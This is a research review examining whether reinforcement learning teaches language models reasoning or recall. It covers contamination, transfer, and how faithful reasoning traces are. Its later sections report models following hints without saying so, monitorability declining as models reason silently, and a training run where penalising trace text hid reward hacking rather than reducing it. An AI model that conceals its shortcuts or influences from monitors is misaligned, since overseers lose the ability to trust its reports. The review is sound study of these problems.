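With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, but these faded on ten-step problems. Reversed rewards made the model collapse. The gain under correct rewards is good evidence of learning beyond recall, because the model had no stored answers to these expressions.

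The failure of random rewards on random arithmetic is weaker evidence that recall explained the gains on MATH-500, because random arithmetic differs from competition problems in more than novelty. Writing Python probably helps little when the model must still do the long decimal arithmetic itself, so we would also expect no gain here if the MATH-500 gains came from the habit of writing Python that Shao and colleagues identified.

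A low starting score can also exaggerate the gain from reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, which marks the text as a conversation, greatly lowers the scores of Qwen base models that were not trained with it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without the template. In an online critique of several such papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat ordinary prompting with a few examples, which requires no training.

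### Tracing recall inside the network

Later work has disputed how much contamination explains. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They also derive a bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too weak to teach a model anything directly. In their account, clipping makes the model more confident, which by itself doesn't guarantee better answers. They cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. A gain under random rewards shows that something other than rewarding correct answers raised the score, but given such varied results, it doesn't show that contamination was the cause.

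In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for recall inside the network by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with spurious rewards. On MATH-500, training lowered the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts a text) on the correct answers but raised it on the full text, including the question. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues take the Qwen result as a sign that the model was getting worse at language in general while getting better at predicting particular answers.

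To find where this happened, Yan and colleagues copied internal values from one layer of the trained model into the untrained one and checked whether it then answered correctly. Copying from the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that researchers often associate with stored facts, restored far more accuracy than copying from the attention heads. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of an answer and that later layers adapt to it. By turning selected units in these layers up or down, they could raise or lower the score on benchmarks they considered contaminated. Llama showed no comparable recovery.

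The intervention is good evidence about which parts of the network the gain depends on. It is weaker evidence that the gain comes from recall, because Yan and colleagues treat every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked, which would include any the model solved by switching to Python. They also use MinervaMath as one of their two contaminated benchmarks because its scores changed so much, yet Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model could complete only 0.37% of its questions exactly (one in 272).

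### Training on the test set

The studies so far concern answers stored in pretraining. Reinforcement learning might also store answers itself, and if so, training on the test questions should give a much higher score than training on other questions from the same benchmark. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, made this comparison and measured the difference as

gap = (score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test set

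The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on training set | Trained on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler (competition problems) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

The gap was 0.7% or less on all four. It was also small for Llama-3-8B, so Qwen's contamination is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

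Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer measure generalisation, because training on the test questions makes no difference. The model trained on the MATH test questions for up to five passes, with rewards based on the correct answers, and still failed 26% of them, so it had evidently not memorised those answers. A possible reason is that, under GRPO, the correct answer never appears in the text the model learns from unless the model writes it first. The model might still memorise the answers with many more passes.

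The model reached 73.6% with only a tenth of the MATH training set, so it learned quickly, and what it learned helped equally on both halves of the benchmark. It could have learned a principle, but it could also have learned a better answer format or a shortcut that works across the whole benchmark.

With SFT, the gap was large. The model scored 42.0% on MATH after training on worked solutions from the training set and 64.2% after training on the test set. Both scores are below the untrained model's 68.8%, so these SFT runs damaged the model and are a poor basis for comparison.

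### Three stress tests

Chen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary split between training and test questions with tests that vary the difficulty, the distance from the training data and the rules.

Similar average scores can hide differences on hard problems. In one experiment, another language model sorted mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty, and a separate copy of the 7B model was trained on each level. The copies' average scores ranged only from 78.6% to 80.1%, but on level-5 problems the copy trained on level 5 scored 64%, while the copy trained on level 1 scored 52%, no better than the untrained model.

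That 64% was on problems from the level-5 copy's training set, where that copy gained 12 points. On new level-5 problems, a copy trained the same way gained only 2.5 points, which would suggest that it had memorised some hard problems after all. But the 3B model gained 3 points on its training problems and 25 on new ones. The new sets appear to have only 40 problems per level, so neither result is reliable.

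Chen and colleagues trained on 2,000 problems with similar wording and content, then tested on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar to the training problems than the last.

| Change from the untrained model (points) | Nearest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B model | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

One problem is worth 1.25 points, so the losses on the farthest set amount to two or three problems. The steady decline across all five sets in both models is more convincing than the switch from gain to loss on the last one. It suggests that training on a narrow set gives an advantage that shrinks as test problems get farther from that set.

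The last test rewrites problems to state a false rule that the model must follow. In one problem, addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. Under this rule, the numerator of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0 is 3 × (0 − 2), or −6, so the answer is 3. The model used the normal order and answered 1. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the rewritten ones, and the 3B model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

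Chen and colleagues call this definitive evidence that the model recites instead of reasoning. But the 7B model followed the new rule in about two fifths of the problems. The study reports no score for the untrained model on this test, so reinforcement learning could have strengthened the habit of using standard rules, weakened it or left it unchanged. Some failures may also come from flawed questions, since reviewers judged about 5% of a sample unsolvable.

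### Transfer between subjects

A benchmark in a subject other than the one a model was trained on is a stronger check for memorised answers, because stored mathematics answers don't help on a law test. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of such transfer, covering mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes law, medicine and finance.

The observational study compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, on 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects used for training and fell by 3.19 points in other subjects. Extreme cases influence these averages. One coding model gained 30 points on code and lost 23 in other subjects, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 on code and 24 in other subjects. The median changes were +1.7 and −2.5 points, and 13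 of the 18 models did better in their training subjects than outside them.

These models differ in their training data, algorithms and starting points, so Hu and colleagues also ran an interventional study. They used GRPO with the same settings to train three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, each on 40,000 problems from a single subject area.

| Training subject | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge-intensive |
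|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Better | Better | Worse |
| Code | Weak, inconsistent transfer | Better | Worse |
| Knowledge-intensive | Better | Little change | Worse |

The copy trained on mathematics gained an average of 3.1 points in mathematics and lost an average of 1.8 outside it. The gap between these two changes grew during training and then levelled off. Training with another algorithm, DAPO, gave a similar result. When the starting model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on mathematics added 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 outside it, so such training does not always lower scores in other subjects.

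Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and code both proceed by definite steps, so a skill learned in one helps in the other, whereas legal or medical questions require judgement and background knowledge. They suggest that knowledge-intensive reasoning also includes structured reasoning, which would explain why training on knowledge-intensive questions helped with mathematics.

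The last row of the table makes this hard to accept, because that copy improved at mathematics while getting worse at its own subject. It may instead have learned something general, such as finishing its answer in the expected form. Format does seem to affect some of these scores. In the observational study, one finance model fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, where the answers are yes, no or maybe. Guessing would get about a third right, so both versions must usually have failed to give an answer that the scorer recognised. Hou and colleagues' multiple-choice results had the same weakness.

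The transfer from mathematics to code is the most useful finding here on whether models learn principles, because a memorised answer to a mathematics problem is not a working program. The failure to transfer to law or medicine is less informative, because a model could learn a general rule of algebra that doesn't help with a contract dispute. The losses in those subjects may reflect forgetting after mathematics training, and they don't show that the model memorised the mathematics.

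### Seen and unseen problems in an open model

Wu and colleagues had to infer what was in Qwen's training data from what the model could complete. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and so could check the data directly. It compared the SFT versions of OLMo 2 with the final versions, which were also trained with RLVR, at three model sizes.

The seen problems include the GSM8K training set, which was part of OLMo 2's training data. The unseen problems are the GSM8K test set, GSM1K and GSM-Symbolic. GSM1K consists of newly written problems in the style of GSM8K, and GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in existing GSM8K problems. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt.

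| Model | GSM8K training set (seen) | GSM8K test set (unseen) | GSM1K (unseen) | GSM-Symbolic (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 21.5% | 17.8% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| 7B, RLVR | 80.2% | 74.3% | 66.6% | 65.7% |
| 13B, SFT | 70.7% | 64.9% | 58.0% | 59.5% |
| 13B, RLVR | 85.7% | 81.0% | 74.9% | 76.5% |
| 32B, SFT | 79.9% | 75.6% | 69.7% | 67.1% |
| 32B, RLVR | 90.1% | 87.6% | 82.4% | 83.4% |

Ye and colleagues argue that SFT at 7B relies on memorised patterns, because it does better on MetaMath, another seen set, than on any unseen one, while RLVR does better on the GSM8K test set than on MetaMath at every size. But MetaMath is a different collection and may be harder or easier. The seen and unseen parts of GSM8K are a closer match, and models score only 2 to 6 points higher on the seen part under either method.

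The gains in accuracy from SFT to RLVR are more informative than the accuracy levels. Across the three model sizes, accuracy rose by 59, 15 and 10 points on the seen half of GSM8K, and by 57, 16 and 12 points on the unseen half. If the gains had come mainly from recalling the seen problems, the unseen half should have gained much less. The gap can be large on factual questions, where a model depends on what it has read. The 32B model scored 80% to 83% on facts from its training data and 42% to 61% on questions about later events.

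The large gain at 7B probably doesn't come entirely from better reasoning. The SFT version solved 17.8% of the test problems on one attempt but 69% within eight. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success regardless of the problem, eight attempts would solve 79%. The actual figure is fairly close to that, which suggests that many failures had little to do with how hard the problem was. The model may often have written its answer in a form the scorer didn't accept, and RLVR may have corrected that. At 32B, the two versions solved 96.3% and 96.5% within eight attempts, so RLVR mainly made the first attempt more reliable.

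RLVR's advantage disappeared on code. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on two sets of short programming problems, neither of which was in the pretraining data.

| Model size | HumanEval: SFT | HumanEval: RLVR | MBPP: SFT | MBPP: RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 42.0% | 40.6% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| 13B | 44.8% | 45.3% | 35.3% | 37.4% |
| 32B | 53.4% | 54.3% | 39.8% | 38.1% |

Ye and colleagues suggest that the reward fits mathematics better than code. A simpler explanation, based on OLMo 2's public training recipe, is that the model's rewards came from mathematics and instruction-following tasks, not programming. If so, these scores measure transfer from mathematics to code and show none, whereas Hu and colleagues found some in another model. The recipe also includes a stage of training on preferred answers between SFT and RLVR, so some of the gains in mathematics may have come from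 that stage rather than from RLVR.

Even with open training data, it is hard to show that a model has not seen a problem before. Ye and colleagues searched for exact text, which misses paraphrases and translations. The 7B RLVR model scored about 8 points lower on the two altered sets than on the GSM8K test set, a larger gap than the one between its scores on the seen and unseen halves of GSM8K. The altered problems may be slightly harder, or the training data may have included reworded copies of the GSM8K test set.

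GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in the original problems but keeps their structure, so a model that had learned a fixed sequence of operations for each familiar type of story would still pass. A high score therefore rules out stored answers but not stored templates. Shao and colleagues noticed something similar in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in a question but stopped writing code when they retold it as a different story. An audit of Guo and colleagues' agent would have the same limit, because the agent could succeed even on new training runs by using scaling rules learned in pretraining.

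## How far written reasoning can serve as evidence

A model often states a rule in its reasoning trace, but that rule may not be the one that produced its choice. In Guo and colleagues' learning-rate case, the agent's stated rule implied a rate of about 0.00098, but the agent submitted twice that.

Researchers can inspect traces in five ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
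|---|---|---|
| Reading chosen examples | That the model never writes the rule | Whether the examples are typical |
| Labelling many traces by strategy or type of step | That the examples were exceptions | Whether the labelled steps affect the answer |
| Checking a stated rule against later choices | That the model follows the rule, if its choices depart from it | Whether another rule predicts the same choices |
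| Editing or removing parts of the trace | That the text has no effect on the answer | Whether the model's unedited text has the same effect |
| Comparing the text with the model's internal activations | That the model settled its answer while writing, if the answer is already readable beforehand | Whether the model uses the information found there |

Guo and colleagues relied mostly on chosen examples. Such examples are weak evidence of how an agent usually works, because an agent that writes a sound rule in only 5% of its traces still produces some good ones to choose from. Pang and Wang solved this problem by labelling every trace, but they studied string puzzles, where written derivations look very different from guesses. In ordinary mathematics, it is harder to tell from the type of step whether the step mattered.

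### Labelled steps from puzzles to mathematics

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on logic puzzles alone and tested it on hard mathematics. They first trained the model to imitate correct puzzle solutions written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. They then applied RLVR with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that adjusts each answer as a whole instead of token by token.

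The team cut each trace into spans of 80 to 250 tokens and gave every span one of nine labels: plan, set up, enumerate, hypothesise, compute, check, backtrack, summarise or other. Language models labelled a sample and agreed with one another 86% of the time. A small classifier trained to reproduce their labels scored 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it labelled the remaining spans.

For OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, the table gives the average number of steps per trace and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

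| | Before puzzle training | After SFT | After ordinary RLVR | After RLVR with a novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 0.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 | slightly below 5.6 |
| Hypotheses | almost 0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | about 1.2 |
| Backtracks | almost 0 | 0.41 | 0.08 | about 0.4 |
| Solved within 32 attempts | 16% | 23% | 29% | 36% |

After SFT on puzzle data that contained no mathematics, the model also checked its work and tried out hypotheses in mathematics. Longer traces explain some of this, because they have room for more steps of every kind, and the number of labelled spans rose from 2.8 to 19.6. Length cannot explain the effect of ordinary RLVR, because calculations rose from 4.6 to 8.1 per trace while hypotheses fell by 70% and backtracks by 80%. The longest unbroken run of set-up, calculation and checking also rose, from 3.2 to 6.6 steps.

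Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that the model's first approach to a familiar puzzle is usually right, so looking for alternatives seldom helps. On the training puzzles, hypotheses and backtracks fell by 95% to 98% within 20 updates while the scores rose. Failing to look for alternatives hurts the model's performance on hard mathematics, where the first approach often fails.

They tested the explanation by rewarding unusual correct answers. They used a frozen copy of the SFT model to measure how unexpected each trace was, based on the trace's 100 least expected tokens. The reward for a correct trace then rose or fell by up to 0.2, depending on how unexpected it was compared with other correct traces for the same puzzle. This change restored many of the lost steps, and the share of problems solved rose from 29% to 36%.

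Changing the training gives better evidence than a correlation between labels and scores, but the evidence linking the result to the lost steps is weak. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary version missed, succeeding in 24 attempts. Only 3 of those 24 traces contained one of the recovery sequences that the explanation depends on, so the other 21 successes need a different explanation. The sequences were still more common among successes than among failures, where they appeared in 8 of 488 traces.

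The gain is also uncertain. The version with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary version missed, and the ordinary version solved 9 that the other missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The 36% comes from the saved version that did best on mathematics, which makes a lucky result more likely. Maniparambil and colleagues describe the labels as a diagnostic tool, not as proof of what caused each solution. The classifier also recognises only one style of trace, so a model that learned to backtrack in unfamiliar words would appear to have stopped backtracking.

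### Hints that models use without mentioning

A faithfulness test introduces a known influence and checks whether the model mentions it. Researchers give the model a multiple-choice question with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, then look at the cases where it gives that answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models sometimes follow such a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

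Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and collected 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint. In 11.8% of these cases, neither the trace nor the final answer mentioned the hint. In many more, the trace mentioned it but the answer did not, so someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases.

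Where models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the type of hint. When the hint appealed to a professor's authority, models acknowledged it in both trace and answer 58.8% of the time. When the hint was of a type that Young classes as unethical, they acknowledged it only in the trace 62.7% of the time. The share of cases in which trace and answer diverged also varied by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

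The 11.8% could be too high or too low. A case counts if the model picks the hinted answer over the right one, even if it would have made that mistake anyway. Suppose a model without hints gets 21% of four-option questions wrong, with its errors spread evenly over the three wrong options. It will choose the hinted option 7% of the time by chance. If the hint raises this to 28%, a quarter of those choices were not caused by the hint, so the model had no influence to acknowledge in those cases.

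A mention of the hint does not prove that the trace accurately describes the hint's role. It is also difficult to judge what counts as a mention. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared two automatic judges on the same kind of test. Claude Sonnet rated 69.7% of cases faithful, while keyword matching combined with a locally run language model rated 82.6% faithful. For hints that appealed to authority or similar social pressure, the two differed by 43 percentage points. A faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the judging method is known, and a ten-point difference between studies may reflect only the choice of judge.

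Hint tests also set a lower bar for traces than the question about principles requires. A model can easily repeat a hint because it is a sentence in the prompt, but a shortcut acquired in training, such as picking the middle width, may not correspond to any sentence the model could repeat. The model might instead describe its choice as a balance between prediction error and computation, because similar text usually gives that explanation.

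### Editing the trace

Editing a model's reasoning trace shows more directly than adding hints to the prompt whether the written reasoning affects the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave out an expected item. One mild version said to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and an extreme version said to avoid him out of hatred for humans. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning influenced the outputs, but the models did not disclose this when asked about their answers.

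This shows that a reasoning trace can affect a model's choice. It also makes the model's later explanation of that choice poor evidence, even when the trace did affect the choice. But the inserted text was not the model's own, and a model may obey a blunt instruction placed in its reasoning while making little use of the sentences it normally writes. A better test would make a small edit to one of the model's own sentences.

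### Traces that belong to other problems

Even when writing a trace improves the answer, the trace's meaning may not be the reason. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) examines this with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The A\* search algorithm solves each maze and records its steps. When it adds a square to its list of squares to explore, it records the number of steps taken so far (g) and an estimate of the steps left (h), and a program can check every such entry. For example, with the start at (2,10) and the goal at (8,3), a move to (3,10) has g = 1. If h counts the rows and columns still to cross, it is 5 + 7, or 12.

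In one study, researchers fine-tuned models on 50,000 mazes with a correct reasoning trace before each path, and compared them with models trained to give the path alone. They also trained models on corrupted traces unrelated to the maze in the prompt, and those models still answered well. If a model answers better when it writes a trace first, that is therefore only weak evidence that it reasons in the way the trace describes.

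*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) concludes more broadly that traces may help by giving the model a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the text means. The paper adds that there is little reason to expect reinforcement learning to make traces more valid, because it usually rewards only the final answer.

Abdulsalam and colleagues' grammar task shows that this expectation can be wrong. Their reward did not check the steps either, but valid steps became more common because invalid ones appeared more often in failed attempts. The results may differ because the answer depends more on the text in the grammar task, where each step rewrites the string that the next step needs, so a false step usually spoils the result. The maze models also learned by imitation, and a model that imitates unrelated records will write unrelated records. Reasoning models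 instead start from pretraining on ordinary language, where words such as "larger" and "lower" already have a use.

The maze result is still relevant to Guo and colleagues' agent. Its fine-tuning examples included repaired episodes, which may have taught it to write text that ends with a good setting, whether or not the reasoning in that text could have led to the setting.

### Problems that are too hard without writing

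Defenders of traces reply that much of this evidence comes from questions a model could answer without writing anything. A model can pick one of four options in a single step and add an explanation afterwards. But if a calculation is too long for the model to hold all the intermediate results in its internal activations, it has to rely on the text for some of them, and an error in the text should then lead to an error in the answer.

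Some evidence supports this. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that longer traces are generally more informative to a monitor, a second model that reads them for signs of misbehaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI also reported that models were poor at following instructions about what their traces should contain, and became worse the longer they reasoned. Neither finding comes from a direct comparison of easy problems with problems that a model cannot solve without writing out its reasoning. Longer traces might be more informative just because they contain more text.

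The reply also depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this limit by how long people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time without a written trace. Using more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks in mathematics, code, puzzles and other areas, the paper found that the limit had doubled roughly once a year.

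The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, has since found a larger jump, although the two studies used different problems. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. That is nearly seven times the previous highest figure among the models tested, about 6 minutes, or an increase of 2.7 doublings. AISI's researchers write in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), that several properties needed for oversight are weakening, some faster than they expected.

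A researcher can therefore no longer assume that a frontier model needed its trace to solve a problem just because a person would need paper. Choosing a learning rate with Step Law takes two powers and a product, which is much less work than a 40-minute competition problem. Guo and colleagues' agent may well need to write the calculation down because it has at most 4 billion parameters, but researchers would have to test that on the agent itself.

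### Why traces become shorter or less complete

Training a model on a task can also shorten the reasoning it writes for that task. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on three kinds of task: multiple-choice questions about code in less common programming languages, school mathematics, and everyday logic. They tracked how long the reasoning traces were, whether the traces and answers were correct, and how accurate the model was with reasoning switched off.

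At first, the traces grew longer but the answers did not improve. Accuracy then rose along with length, and once accuracy levelled off, the traces became shorter. By the end, the models maintained their performance even without a trace. Singh and colleagues compare this to someone learning a skill, who at first has to think through each step and later performs it automatically.

A model that had memorised answers would produce the same curve, because it wouldn't need written working either. Singh and colleagues also tested each model on the two benchmarks it had not been trained on, and its scores on them began to fall rapidly once its reasoning traces started to shorten. That fits a model that is becoming narrower at least as well as one that has learned a general skill. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to switch off reasoning and test the model on altered versions of the task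 it was trained on.

Fewer traces were correct even as the answers improved. This may be weaker evidence against faithfulness than it seems, because a trace counted as correct only if it contained no false statement and skipped no step, so a brief but accurate trace could fail. The measurements are also sparse, since the team recorded results every 50 iterations in a run of 100. Traces can also shorten for other reasons, as in Si and colleagues' experiments, where ideas with longer reasoning failed more often.

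OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds different causes for two abilities in frontier models. The ability to solve problems without written reasoning improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can instead increase the ability to include or omit particular content in the written reasoning on request. The paper describes both measures as imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can read a model.

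The finding about control complicates OpenAI's result from March, in which more post-training was associated with less control. The effect of reinforcement learning probably depends on what the training rewards. Control also varies between developers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its traces than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist.

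An omission in written reasoning is harder to interpret when the model can control what it writes. AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. Those models were told to omit the content, and the tests do not measure how often models do so unprompted. OpenAI has also seen agents write noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored, so monitoring can change the trace.

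### A penalty that changed the text more than the behaviour

Google's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, gives figures from a small training run, outside any production model, in which the reward depended on the written reasoning. The model could raise its reward with shortcuts that satisfied the check without doing the task properly, known as reward hacking.

Over the run, vocabulary associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the trace did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, shortcut talk stayed about constant, which suggests the pressure on the text caused the change.

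Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start and 11 went unmentioned. If the true number grew at the same rate as the signs of shortcuts in the solutions, there were 126 at the end, and about 46 went unmentioned. A researcher who tracked only the vocabulary would have reported that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

The same figures can be used to estimate how strongly a trace that mentions no shortcut counts as evidence that none was taken. Suppose a solution is equally likely to be honest or a shortcut, and honest solutions never mention shortcuts. If 11.2% of shortcuts go unmentioned, a trace that mentions none lowers the probability of a shortcut from 50% to 0.112/1.112, or about 10%. If 36.4% go unmentioned, the probability falls only to about 27%. The trace is useful evidence in both cases, but its strength depends on how often shortcuts go unmentioned. Training can change that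 rate, and researchers can measure it only by some means other than the trace.

Guo and colleagues' reward did not score the wording of the reasoning trace, so training did not directly encourage the agent to hide anything. Its traces may still be incomplete for more ordinary reasons, so it is better to examine the agent's choices first.

### A protocol for a configuration agent

An inspection should begin with the rule the agent states in its reasoning traces. Researchers read a random sample of traces from the training experiments and turn the rule into a formula that predicts one setting for each new case. Before the test, they record these predictions alongside those of a shortcut and of copying. They then choose cases where the predictions differ.

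In an invented version for learning rates, the seven options are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.008 and 0.016. The prompt shows one of two sets of best rates, each from three runs that used less compute.

| Cheaper run | Best rate, set A | Best rate, set B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million parameters, 2 billion tokens | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| 200 million parameters, 8 billion tokens | 0.004 | 0.001 |
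| 400 million parameters, 2 billion tokens | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Doubling the parameters halves the best rate in set A and doubles it in set B. Using four times as many tokens doubles the best rate in both sets. The agent then has to choose a rate for a larger or longer run.

| What the agent uses | Set A; 1.6 billion parameters, 8 billion tokens | Set B; same run | Set A; 400 million parameters, 32 billion tokens |
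|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in the runs shown | 0.0005 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Set A's trends as a fixed rule, starting from the closest model size | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.004 |
| The best rate of the closest model size, copied | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The middle of the menu | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

For the first entry, the agent would start from 0.004 at 8 billion tokens and halve it three times to get 0.0005, because 1.6 billion parameters is three doublings from 200 million. Set B reverses the trend in size, so the agent would instead double 0.001 three times to get 0.008. An agent that relies on "larger models need lower rates" from pretraining would not follow this reversal. It would still be applying a principle, probably the right one for real training runs, but not one it had drawn from the experiments in its prompt.

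This test counts only the agent's first choice. The agent should receive no result afterwards, because a search could correct a poor guess and the permuted-label test already covers the use of results. About twenty different target runs would be more informative than hundreds of attempts at one, because repeated attempts mainly measure the agent's randomness. The untrained model and the SFT-only model should be tested on the same cases. If they make the same choices, reinforcement learning did not teach the rule.

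Next, a reader who sees the reasoning trace but not the submitted learning rate writes down the rate the trace implies. With seven options, random guesses would match the agent's choice about 14% of the time, so agreement has to be well above that. The published learning-rate trace would have failed this check.

Researchers can then edit one sentence of the agent's text. On the first run with set A, they replace "larger models need lower rates" with "larger models need higher rates" and let the agent continue. If the agent calculates from its text, it should now multiply the 400-million-parameter model's rate of 0.001 by 4 for two doublings in size and by 2 for the extra tokens, which gives 0.008. If it still submits 0.0005, that sentence did not determine the choice. Where the activations are available, researchers can also use a probe to test whether the final rate is predictable before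 the agent writes anything, as Pang and Wang did for strategies. The probe has to predict the rate better than a prediction based on the prompt alone.

In the last run, the agent submits a rate immediately, without writing out any reasoning. If its choices get worse, it needed the written reasoning. If it still chooses 0.0005, 0.008 and 0.004, it used the trends in the runs it was shown, because none of the other three explanations predicts that pattern.

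## New strategies or reweighted old ones

Traces and choices can show which method a trained model uses, but not where the model got it. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model a new method or made it use an existing one more often. To find out, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem and check whether it ever succeeds.

Knowing whether reinforcement learning adds new strategies or reweights old ones isn't enough to tell whether the model has learned a principle. Suppose a model learned a sound rule of algebra in pretraining but applied it in only one answer out of fifty. If reinforcement learning makes it apply the rule every time, the training has added no strategy, but the model now reliably works from a principle.

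### Success within k attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k sampled attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − s)^k

If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1% with one attempt and 92% with 256. In practice, researchers draw n attempts, count the correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of them include a correct one. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k = 5, that chance is 1 − 56/252, or 78%, because 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only failures.

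Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls, as in this invented benchmark of two problems.

| | Success rate, easier problem | Success rate, harder problem | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0.05% | 47.5% | 56% |

One argument holds that if the base model solves as many problems as the trained one when both get enough attempts, training has made existing strategies more likely without adding new ones. This argument is incomplete because a correct final answer may be a lucky guess, and two models may solve the same problem by different strategies.

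### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. In one set of experiments, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and kept 821 others for testing.

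| Updates | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The pass@1 columns also provide evidence about memorising. Over the first 150 updates, the model improved almost equally on the training problems and the new ones. Over the next 300, it gained 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones. By then it had made about 29 passes over the training set. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, where training on the test questions gave no advantage, the model made at most five passes. Later training on a small set therefore seems to strengthen something specific to those problems.

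With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer to a given problem 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning traces for the hardest problems the base model had solved. They found at least one trace with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems.

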